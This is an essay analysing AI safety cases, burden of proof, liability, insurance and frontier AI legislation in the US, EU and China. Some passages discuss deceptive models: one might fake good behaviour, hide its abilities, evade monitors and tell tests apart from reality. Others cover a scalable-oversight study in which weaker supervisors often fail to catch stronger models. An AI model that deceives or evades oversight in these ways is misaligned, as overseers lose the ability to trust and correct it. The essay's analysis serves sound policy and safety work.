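
METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026. Anthropic has promised similar reports for all future models that advance the frontier. METR also reviewed another Anthropic report's section on the dangers of automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what the company provided, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Outsiders rarely get this much access to an AI company, but METR still depends heavily on what Anthropic tells it, and a developer that wanted to mislead its reviewers would have many opportunities.

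In September 2026 OpenAI said that safety cases should come before frontier training runs. It had already put its largest planned run on hold in August to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports. During the hold it used smaller-scale training to study how its models behave and whether its safeguards work. A safety case made before training has to predict the behaviour of a model that doesn't exist yet. It is especially hard to argue that the model will lack dangerous abilities, because larger runs are meant to produce abilities that smaller models lack.

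### Proving a negative

A developer can show that a model is dangerous by getting it to do something dangerous, but failing to do so doesn't show that the model is safe. People sometimes conclude that developers can't meet a requirement to demonstrate safety, because nobody can prove that a model will never do something dangerous.

However, a safety case only has to show that harm is unlikely enough in a stated setting, which doesn't require proof. Clymer and colleagues think GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and hardly anyone would disagree, although nobody has proved it. The objection is stronger for recent models because they already have dangerous abilities or are much closer to having them. But this is a problem of evidence rather than logic, so better research might solve it.

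### Tests without a theory

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) that present methods can't produce much better evidence of safety. A test predicts how a product will behave in other conditions only if some theory connects those conditions to the test. A car that withstands a crash at 50 km/h will also withstand one at 30, because the forces are smaller. They think deep learning, the method behind recent AI breakthroughs, has no comparable theory, because a trained model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret.

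In one thought experiment, a regulator tests a talking toy by making six requests, some of them dangerous. The toy refuses all the dangerous requests and accepts the others. But the dangerous requests all happen to contain the word "help", and the safe ones don't, so the toy may have learned only to refuse any request containing that word. Such a toy would pass the test but still tell a child how to build a bomb if the child didn't say "help". The regulator could add more requests, but would have no way of knowing what other shortcuts the toy had learned.

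Medicines are uncertain too, but when a drug causes unexpected harm, Stanovsky and colleagues argue, scientists can correct their theory of how it works, whereas deep learning has no theory to correct. They conclude that regulators "cannot be certain about it to any extent".

This goes too far. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it works, and they had good reason to believe it was fairly safe. If testers use a fair sample of the situations a product will meet, the results are evidence about the other situations, even without a theory of how the product works. A driving system that has safely covered millions of miles in a city will probably cover the next thousand safely too. The objection is much more serious for catastrophe, because testers can't sample situations in which a model has a real opportunity to seize control. They can only imitate them,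 and a model might detect the difference.

Stanovsky and colleagues would require a human to approve every AI decision in high-risk uses, however well the system does in tests, and would put warning labels on low-risk products. Human approval could work for a system that recommends medical treatments. It would be much harder for an agent that takes thousands of steps to complete a task because, as Stanovsky and colleagues recognise, a person who has to approve every step may soon approve them all without looking.

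### Whether a strict standard is a ban

Miotti thinks developers should have to prove safety, but admits that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". The evidence he suggests includes showing that the company is aware of every fact its model has learned. No frontier developer could do this today, so a law that required it would in effect ban new frontier models. Miotti might accept that, since he would also prohibit companies from training models with more than 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the limit that Aguirre proposes.

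Supporters of a strict standard can say that a ban is the right result if nobody can show that a system is safe. This position is consistent, but they have to defend the losses a ban would cause, and they can't also promise that the law will only give developers some extra paperwork.

They can also make the standard less strict. Many narrow AI systems could pass with a short inability argument. For a frontier model, a regulator could accept the kind of evidence Anthropic collected, provided well-informed reviewers agreed the risk was very low. This might mean a delay of several months, but not a ban. People with a high p(doom) may well think this standard isn't strict enough.

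Developers of the most powerful systems might still be unable to meet a standard between these. Suppose a model can do almost everything that human experts can. Its developer would have to show that even the most capable governments couldn't steal it, because a thief could remove the safeguards. The developer would also have to show that the model isn't faking good behaviour. If excellent test results brought the probability of faking down to 2% and the limit was 0.1%, the developer would still need new evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 20. Finding it might take years. A company that waited would probably fall behind its rivals, and it could easily persuade itself that they were more reckless and that waiting would make the world less safe.

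This is a good reason not to rely on companies to hold themselves to a high standard. A law that applied to all of them would stop domestic rivals from taking advantage of a company that waited, but it wouldn't stop foreign rivals or make the missing evidence easier to find.

### Starting the argument earlier

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without most of the method. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when they start the design and keep revising it until the system goes out of use. AI researchers have mostly written about whether a finished model is safe to release. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it did well in tests. The equivalent for AI might include keeping dangerous biology out of the training data, or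 avoiding designs that make a model's reasoning harder to read.

They also warn against "paper safety", in which a company writes a long document to justify a decision it has already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases on similar grounds, and would rather developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence, as long as the developer starts early enough for the evidence to change the design.

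As another protection, Clymer and colleagues suggest having outside experts write a "risk case" that sets out how the system could fail, so that the regulator hears both sides, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventor of risk cases wanted them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. This history doesn't show that the idea would fail for AI. The Nimrod disaster is a strong reason to have someone look for what the safety case has missed, and METR already does part of this in its reviews.

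The criticism about timing is more persuasive. A safety case about release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. But starting earlier doesn't solve the problem of evidence. AI developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect a model, whereas engineers can usually predict how a thicker turbine blade will behave. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of their field's quantitative methods may not work for frontier AI.

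### Whether the result can be a number

Tegmark wants companies to make a quantitative case for safety. Anthropic didn't give a probability for Opus 4 because its staff didn't understand the nine risk paths well enough to agree on one. Researchers have nevertheless proposed probability limits that developers would have to meet. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example, while Wasil and colleagues would allow only 0.001% for loss of control, even though two people worked on both papers.

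Testers could verify a failure limit of one in a million for some products. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, and the trials are a fair sample of real use, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. They would therefore need about three million trials, which is practical for a translation program. For loss of control, a realistic trial would give a model a real opportunity to escape or take over, and a failure might be the catastrophe itself. Testers can run millions of simulations, but these are evidence of safety only if the model would behave the same way in reality.

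A developer could instead calculate the risk from its parts, as engineers do for reactors. Suppose each of Anthropic's three original arguments had a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, all three would be wrong only one time in a million. But a model that was very good at deception could hide its abilities, pretend to have good intentions and evade the monitors, so all three arguments would fail together. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is that good at deception and means harm, the total risk is at least 1 in 1,000, however small the other probabilities are. Reactor engineers have the same problem with fires that disable several safety systems at once, but they can study past fires.

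Tegmark has also cited a 92% failure rate for attempts to control a stronger AI system by having weaker ones supervise it. He and three colleagues studied this method in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had AI models play four games in which one side tries to supervise or catch the other, and used the results to estimate how well a chain of supervisors would work, with each model checking a somewhat stronger one. For a final system 400 Elo points stronger than the first supervisor, they estimated that supervision would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debating game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in a search for hidden flaws in code and 9.4% in a war game. On the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, a 400-point lead means scoring about ten times as much as the opponent.

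The failure rates therefore ranged from about 48% to 91%. Tegmark's 92% is close to the highest of these, and supervision does fail more often when the gap in ability is larger, but his figure applies to particular games and a particular gap. Losing one of these games is also very different from losing control of the world. The results do support his view that nobody can yet make a safety case for superintelligence, since even a 48% failure rate is far above one in a million.

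British regulators often require companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" instead of setting a single limit. A company has to keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement in safety. A regulator can apply this rule without knowing the total risk, by asking whether the developer has left out any reasonably practicable precaution.

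But the regulator still needs some idea of how much risk a precaution removes, and Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity of an existential catastrophe appears to be infinite, which brings back the problem of Pascal's wager. If the loss is finite, people who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% and at 90% could both tell Anthropic to fix its file permissions. They would probably disagree about whether it should also have delayed Opus 4 by five months to finish its report.

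## Liability and gradual standards instead of prior approval

If nobody can write a convincing safety case for the most advanced models, a law that demands one will keep those models off the market. A legislature could instead let developers build and release models until someone gets hurt or clear evidence of danger appears. Ball prefers this default, which doesn't depend on an agreed probability of catastrophe either.

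### Paying for harm afterwards

A court in a liability case can look at harm that has already happened instead of predicting it. A developer that puts the risk at 0.01% can act on its own estimate without persuading anyone, but may have to pay damages if it is wrong. Insurers price the risk before any harm occurs by charging careless companies more. As companies learn from accidents and lawsuits, they tend to settle on similar precautions, which governments can turn into formal standards.

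Ball says on The Cognitive Revolution that the United States has traditionally regulated technology in this order. He says officials who write standards before anyone has experience with the technology tend to make them unrealistic and burdensome. When he spoke, people had already sued AI companies over physical harm they blamed on chatbots, and he expected the companies to lose some of these cases.

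Some kinds of liability require a court to estimate how likely the harm was. Strict liability does not, because a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, a developer pays only if it took too little care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. A court that applied this test to AI would have to estimate the probability that the developer and its critics had disagreed about.

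Courts can avoid calculating risks by asking whether a company was as careful as its competitors, but this excuses everyone if the whole industry is careless. Ball suggested an even more lenient rule in the debate, under which companies may release a technology as long as they aren't reckless or grossly negligent. A stricter alternative would let developers release a technology without prior approval but require them to prove, after an accident, that they took enough care, as airlines must when passengers bring large claims after a crash.

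### What a regulator might turn into

Much of Ball's case for waiting is about how an approval body would use its power. In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, a 2024 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he argued that AI will threaten established professions even when it works well, so people will always have a reason to use a regulator's powers against a useful model. The Alexander Hamilton Institute, on whose board he sits, says he distinguishes rules about people's conduct with AI from rules about the models themselves, and fears that politics will infect the rules about models over time.

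In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Ball cited Nevada and Illinois laws that stop chatbots from providing mental health services, which he calls interest-group politics. He also cited American workplace rules that require a person to carry out some inspections a drone could do. But neither state needed a frontier AI regulator to pass its law, so professions can evidently get protection without one. Ball could reply that an agency with a veto over a general-purpose model would be a much more powerful tool for them, because it could block every use of the model at once.

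Tegmark agreed that regulation could become very political, which is one reason to begin with his single requirement about overthrowing the government and leave the rest to a broader debate. Ball's view was close to his. He said that if credible people designed a test for this danger, the companies would probably run it without a law. They still disagree about who should decide when the result is unclear, and Ball doubts that a legislature would keep the regulator's job that narrow.

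Ball also objects that early rules are hard to change. For example, future models may learn new skills while they work, but nobody knows how they will do it, and Ball doesn't want a law to assume a particular method. Today's rules might need little change if models learn by keeping a very long record of past conversations. But a model that learns by changing its own weights could be quite different a week after a regulator approved it.

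He also worries about concentrated power. He expects a ban to create a research monopoly, and he thinks strict limits on computing power would force governments to control chips like uranium and monitor what people do with their computers. He most fears a society in which a few people control AI, a middle class lives off legal privileges, and everyone else has little to contribute. He thinks licensing makes this more likely and that freely available models might prevent it, though he admits they could turn out to be terrible. This is a strong objection to a ban with one authorised laboratory, but it is weaker against Tegmark's licensing plan, because any company that met the standard could get a licence. Expensive tests would still reduce the number of applicants.

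Finally, Ball thinks forecasters overstate harm because they assume society won't adapt to AI. He said that anyone shown the AI tools of 2025 in 2020 would have predicted ruined elections and no more software engineers. This is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts about jobs and politics, where people have years to respond. They might not have that long in a pandemic or after losing control of an AI system.

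### Rivals abroad

A country that slows its own developers may fall behind countries that don't. Ball considers this a major drawback of prior approval, though he describes losing the AI race to China as a bad outcome, not his nightmare. An international agreement would remove the problem if governments could check that others were complying. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, argues that checking compliance is fundamentally harder for AI than it was for earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses.

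Tegmark replies that people confuse two races. One is for economic, technological and military dominance, which countries win by building powerful tools they can control. The other, which he calls a suicide race, is to be the first to release a superintelligence that nobody can control. He is confident that the Chinese government would never let a company build something that might overthrow it. As evidence, he says Elon Musk warned senior Chinese officials about this in spring 2023, and that China issued its first AI regulations within a month or so. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because China had already regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022 and published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023.

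Tegmark's answer to the foreign-competition objection also requires Chinese leaders to believe that they would lose control of superintelligence. If their estimate of the risk is closer to Ball's, they have much less reason to stop. Ball told 80,000 Hours that the Chinese government didn't seem to take very advanced AI that seriously, and that it might act dangerously if it started taking it seriously late and felt far behind.

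The objection matters more the longer a rule delays AI development. A few weeks of tests would give a foreign rival little advantage, but a 20-year delay could give it an enormous one.

### Supervising companies like banks

Ball doesn't want to leave everything to the courts. He and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers as whole companies, and he told 80,000 Hours that bank supervision might be a good model. Bank examiners can issue a "matter requiring attention" to tell a bank that it has broken no rule but is doing something that could get out of hand. They might return six months later to check whether the bank has dealt with it. An AI supervisor could similarly tell a developer that its test environments were poorly secured, without having to estimate the probability of human extinction.

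Ball would like several private organisations to do this work, with the government licensing and auditing them. The idea comes partly from Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Ball says he is about 65% to 70% happy with it. *Liability for Misuse of Models* discusses an earlier version of his plan, in which a developer that meets a private body's standards is protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse. Ball presents that version as temporary and expects that a very different one may be needed later (quoted in *Liability for Misuse of Models*). Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, supports the general vision provided that AI companies keep developing AI in a competitive market.

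By 2026 the US executive branch was considering something similar. According to Lawfare, a self-regulatory organisation would write legally binding rules for every frontier developer, and developers could appeal to a government agency and then to the federal courts. Critics fear that the industry would capture the organisation or that its rules would stifle development.

The comparison with banks is less favourable to Ball's position than it first appears. A bank needs a charter before it can open, so banking has a form of prior approval too, though for the company and not for each product. Examiners can also find a problem without getting it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The government could protect the bank's depositors afterwards, but it may have no comparable way to repair the damage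 from an AI catastrophe.

### How Ball changed his mind

A permissive default can be revised before a disaster happens, as Ball's own change of mind shows. In early 2024 he attacked the first draft of SB 1047 in an article called "California's effort to strangle AI". Based on the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3, he saw little reason to think that just training larger ones would produce the cyber and biological dangers the bill was about. But he said he would change his mind if a model could reason deliberately and did much better as a result.

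Late amendments brought him closer to supporting the bill, though he still thought its liability provisions were premature and disliked its compute threshold. Within about a month, OpenAI released an early version of o1, which reasoned in the way he had described. He later supported SB 53. By then the evidence had changed, but the new bill also suited him better, and he had come to understand its supporters.

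Ball treated this as an example of how policy should follow evidence. It is a fairly good one because he named the evidence in advance, it appeared before anyone was hurt, and he acted on it. Wiblin notes that Ball also favours early action where the threat is already clear. For instance, quantum computers will probably be able to break much of today's encryption, so governments and companies are already replacing it.

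The method can be too slow, however. California enacted SB 53 about a year after o1 came out, and a model's abilities can change a lot in a year. Ball told 80,000 Hours that the delay had done little harm, since there had been no catastrophe that SB 1047 would have prevented. But a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is low. Such a year would have a 90% chance of happening even if the annual risk were 10%, and would be only about 1.1 times as likely if the risk were 0.01%, so it should barely change anyone's estimate.

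### Policies that help at any estimate

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor said that some policies would help whether the risk was high or negligible, but left the details for later. They gave some of those details in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give people time to adapt. They recommend resilience, which means preparing in advance so that society can limit the damage when something goes wrong.

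They argue that a model often lacks the context to determine how someone will use its work. The same marketing email may be honest or part of a fraud, so filtering emails can be a better defence than having the model refuse to write them. They also argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands creates a single point of failure, because one theft could expose a society that has prepared no other defences. The policies they favour include whistleblower protection and better reporting of AI incidents.

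In their interview, Ball and Wiblin looked for similar policies. Wiblin put the chance of a rogue AI catastrophe at around 10%, far above Ball's figure, and asked which measures would reduce it without placing large burdens on people who disagreed. Ball thought everything on his list would be useful in many possible futures. The table includes several of the measures they discussed.

| Policy | Benefit even if catastrophe is very unlikely | Main cost or weakness |
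|---|---|---|
| Developers publish safety plans and intended model behaviour | Customers and courts can judge whether a company took care | Some staff time, and a risk of revealing secrets |
| Research into how models work | More reliable products | May not succeed in time |
| Screening of orders for genetic material | Makes ordinary crime and accidents less likely | Criminals can split an order into short pieces |
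| Identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power | Makes fraud and cyberattacks harder | Some loss of privacy |
| Disease monitoring, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccine production | Fewer deaths from natural diseases | Probably many billions of dollars |

The first policy also makes liability work better. After the governor vetoed SB 1047, Ball told Lawfare that published safety plans would help clarify what counts as reasonable care. The policy is probably cheap enough for almost everyone to accept, and so are genetic screening and identity checks if they are limited to a few suppliers and large customers. Modest public funding for research should also be acceptable. The health measures cost much more, but a government might be able to justify them by the ordinary illness they prevent.

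Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 90% can support everything in the table and still think it is far too little. Cleaner air could slow an engineered virus, but it wouldn't help regain control of a superintelligence. Some resilience policies might be harmful if Tegmark is right. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that encouraging the open release of models could be one of them, since it spreads defensive tools but also makes a dangerous model impossible to recall.

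### A bill for $100 trillion

In the debate, Ball imagined a court finding OpenAI liable for perhaps $100 trillion in damages after someone used its model to create a pandemic. Even a payment that bankrupted OpenAI would leave most of the damage uncompensated.

Because a developer can't lose more than it is worth, liability can give it too little incentive to prevent a pandemic. Suppose a $5 billion precaution would lower the chance of a pandemic that causes $100 trillion in damage by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $100 billion to the public, but it saves a developer worth $1 trillion only $1 billion in expected damages, so the developer has no financial reason to spend the $5 billion. A developer worth $1 billion would save only $1 million, so smaller companies have even less incentive to prevent such a disaster.

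Ball made the same general point to 80,000 Hours. A company that would go bankrupt either way has little reason to take extra care. He called this the canonical argument for regulation, but said the evidence about how companies behave was conflicting. He also said that in the 1970s, lawsuits over side effects drove companies out of vaccine manufacturing in the United States, because they had to pay for the harm but received only part of the benefit. Liability for AI could therefore be too weak to prevent catastrophes and too harsh on useful products that sometimes cause ordinary harm.

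### Insurance and near misses

Governments could require developers to buy insurance so that more money is available to pay for harm. An insurer can also inspect a developer and refuse coverage until the developer fixes a problem. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes combining compulsory insurance with punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation for the victim's harm.

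No insurer could cover $100 trillion, but one might offer $100 billion. A fair premium, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, is the cover multiplied by the probability of a claim. That would be $10 million a year if the insurer put the chance of a full claim at 0.01% a year, and $1 billion at 1%. Although insurers have no more past AI catastrophes to learn from than anyone else, their own money is at stake, which is a good reason to take their estimates more seriously than survey answers. But a developer will tend to buy from the cheapest insurer, so compulsory insurance replaces an agreed probability with the estimate of the least worried insurer. If a catastrophe would also bankrupt that insurer, it has the same reason as the developer to ignore the worst cases.

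The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. In 1957 insurers had no record of reactor accidents and would offer only $60 million of cover for a plant, although WASH-740 estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion of property damage. Congress added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability at $560 million. This helped companies build reactors, but it left the public to bear most of the risk from the worst accidents.

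The punitive damages Weil proposes are meant to make companies pay for the risk of an uninsurable catastrophe while they still can. Suppose a model helps someone release a virus, which health officials contain after it has caused $10 million of harm. If one in every 1,000 such releases would lead to a $100 trillion pandemic, the expected loss from each release is $100 billion. A court could add this sum to the $10 million, and a developer worth $1 trillion could pay it. The threat of such a payment would give the developer a strong reason to prevent even small releases.

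However, the court would have to estimate how close the near miss had come to catastrophe. If only one release in a million would lead to the pandemic, the right sum would be $100 million, a thousand times less. American courts would also struggle to award the larger sum under current law, because the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation for actual harm. And some catastrophes may have no near misses to punish. For example, a model that could hide its intentions might give no warning until it had a real chance of success.

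### Learning from mistakes

Tegmark accepts that learning from mistakes worked well for fire and cars. Governments introduced seat belts and speed limits after people died in car accidents. He thinks this method stops working once a technology is so powerful that even one mistake is too many. His examples are hydrogen bombs, which people may not buy even if they would be liable for the damage, and plutonium, which he may not experiment with in his MIT laboratory even if he promises to be careful. He puts superintelligence in the same category but would leave most AI tools to ordinary liability.

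Ball accepts that some risks need more than liability, but he doesn't think anyone has shown that superintelligence is one of them. He also expects developers to behave sensibly if they see real danger. He thinks that if a model seemed able to overthrow the government, the leading companies would withhold it and call the authorities. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide wouldn't have sold it either if they had known the harm it would cause.

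OpenAI's decision to delay Astra supports Ball's view, because the company acted on a warning before release. But ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own safety commitments over the past two years. ARI campaigns for federal rules, so it isn't neutral, but voluntary caution does depend on companies continuing to choose it.

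Ball's approach relies on mistakes like the break-in at Hugging Face, which did limited damage and led OpenAI to tighten its security. Developers and governments may be able to correct AI's dangers in time if those dangers keep appearing first in limited incidents, but not if the first serious loss of control is too severe to recover from. Nobody can tell from the incidents so far which will happen, so people have to rely on their own view of how AI will develop.

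### The estimate behind each default

A legislature can choose either default without naming a probability, but each choice makes more sense at some probabilities than at others. In the earlier example of a five-year delay, the dividing line was about 0.15%. A legislature that accepted the example's other figures and cared only about the number of deaths would be treating the probability as lower than that if it let the company go ahead, and higher if it made the company wait.

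Legislators may have other reasons, such as distrust of regulators or a belief that companies should answer for the risks they create. But if they rely on liability, they assume that the first big mistake will leave someone able to sue and someone able to pay. Requiring approval instead assumes that catastrophe is likely enough to justify what everyone loses by waiting.

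## Where AI laws and bills place the burden

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws on frontier models while experts still disagreed about the probability of catastrophe. None of these laws contains a figure for that probability, so legislators evidently didn't need to agree on one. But they also don't require developers to persuade a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it, which is the rule Tegmark wants.

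The American laws also cover harms much smaller than extinction. California's law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A severe cyberattack might meet that threshold, and someone who puts the probability of an AI takeover at 0.01% can still think such an attack quite likely. A law about such attacks is therefore easier to agree on.

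### California's first attempt

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The first version required developers to decide before training whether they could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that their model would have a hazardous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If they couldn't, they had to add safeguards and accept further duties.

Legislators softened this before they passed the bill that August. The final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such a harm.

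Even this bill would not have required prior approval. A developer would have written its own safety plan, hired an outside auditor every year and judged for itself whether the remaining risk was reasonable. If the state's attorney general disagreed, he would have had to sue and persuade a court. So the developer would have had to produce evidence, but the state would have carried the burden of persuasion. As in a negligence case, the court would have needed some view of how probable the harm was.

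Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models for their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. So his stated reasons had little to do with disagreement among experts. But industry opponents had called the dangers speculative, and Newsom might have signed an imperfect bill if he had thought catastrophe likely.

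### What three states enacted

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and issue a report with each new model. They must also tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and can't punish employees who warn of danger. The law doesn't ban risky releases, but a violation of its requirements can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

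The company chooses its own risk thresholds, and no official has to approve a release. A developer willing to accept a 1% chance of disaster could apparently comply by saying so and following its plan. It would then have to explain that number to customers, journalists and perhaps a court.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents SB 53 as a response to a dilemma. Acting too early may entrench bad policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious danger. SB 53 requires companies to disclose evidence about the risks so that later policies can be better. A person can support this with almost any estimate of the probability of catastrophe, as long as they are prepared to learn from what the companies publish.

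New York also dropped a ban on releasing risky models. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have stopped large developers from releasing a model if the release created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to replace much of it, including the ban, with rules modelled on California's. Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers from 2027.

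So in both states the legislature passed disclosure rules and a ban on unreasonably risky releases, but the governor accepted only the disclosure rules. This fits the earlier argument that rules that demand little of companies can win support from people with very different estimates. It doesn't prove that argument, because companies also lobbied against both bills and neither governor wanted to drive AI firms away.

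Illinois has since enacted SB 315, which adds independent audits. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. An audit adds less if the auditor checks only whether a company followed its own plan, because a company with a very lax plan could pass an honest audit.

Even a disclosure bill can fail. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration has opposed state AI laws in general, so the bill's failure is weak evidence about whether legislators disagreed over the risk.

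### Europe and China

The EU's AI Act goes further than the state laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but sets no limit on either.

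In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how companies can comply. A company that signs it has to set and justify criteria for acceptable risk, and go ahead with a model only if the model meets them. The company can estimate the probability of harm in numbers or in words. It normally sends the Commission's AI Office a report on a model before putting it on the market, but doesn't have to wait for permission.

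This formally puts the burden on the developer, since a model with unacceptable risk should stay off the market. But the developer also judges first whether it has met that burden. Two companies could study the same model, choose different criteria, and reach opposite decisions without either breaking the code. The arrangement resembles the EU's rules for ordinary chemicals. The Commission can restrict or recall a model after its release, and has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

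China has something closer to prior approval. Since 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has generally had to pass a security assessment and register first. The official testing standard includes percentages, such as a requirement that a model refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it shouldn't answer. But the tests mainly cover forbidden content, such as attacks on the state, and testers can calculate a refusal rate by counting refusals. They have no similar way to count catastrophes.

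### The FRONTIER Act

The United States still had no federal law on frontier models in early December 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's rules on safety plans closely followed the state laws. In July, the two representatives moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

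The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains an explicit test of acceptable risk. A developer's precautions are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the "probability and magnitude" of both. The bill gives no number for either. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would have to hire a licensed independent organisation to apply the test.

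Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $100 billion, and its worst case is the death of everyone in the United States, the $3.4 quadrillion loss from the earlier example. An assessor who thinks the model adds a one-in-a-million chance of this expects a loss of $3.4 billion and would find the risk acceptable. Another who thinks it adds a one-in-10,000 chance expects a loss of $340 billion and would find the risk unacceptable. Congress could pass the bill without settling which estimate is right, but the assessors would have to settle that themselves.

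The developer hires its own assessor, so it has a reason to look for an optimistic one. To limit this, the bill requires assessors to be independent of the AI industry, and the government would revoke the licence of any assessor that had approved models with inadequate precautions. But nobody can easily show that an estimate of one in a million was too low until something goes wrong.

The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only by finding an "imminent catastrophic risk"; an unfavourable assessment alone would not be enough. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary renewed it with a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

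So the government would carry the burden of persuasion, but the developer would have to stop while the two sides argued. The order could cover training and internal use as well as release, which would matter in a case like the break-in at Hugging Face. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls FRONTIER "a visibility bill at heart" with a strong enforcement power attached.

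Another bill from July has a trigger that might not have covered the incident behind the bill. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The act would make companies keep the ability to shut down their systems, and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. But it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began in a test with an unreleased model.

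### Two drafts that divide the burden differently

Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that Senate negotiators were discussing a bill in September that would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The Commerce Secretary might be able to request proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court.

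This draft would put more of the burden on developers than SB 53 does, because they would have to give the government evidence of reasonable care on request. They still wouldn't need prior approval and could release a model unless the government stepped in. Stan (2026) notes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

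Anthropic's own draft, which became public in October, leaves more of the burden on the government. Developers would have to test their models, publish the results and let independent evaluators review them. But the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft bars every other agency from suspending a model.

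If OpenAI had released Astra in August, while the company still couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, the Commerce Department could hardly have persuaded a judge of an imminent risk just by saying that nobody had ruled one out. Under a rule that puts the burden of persuasion on the developer, the same uncertainty would have kept the model off the market.

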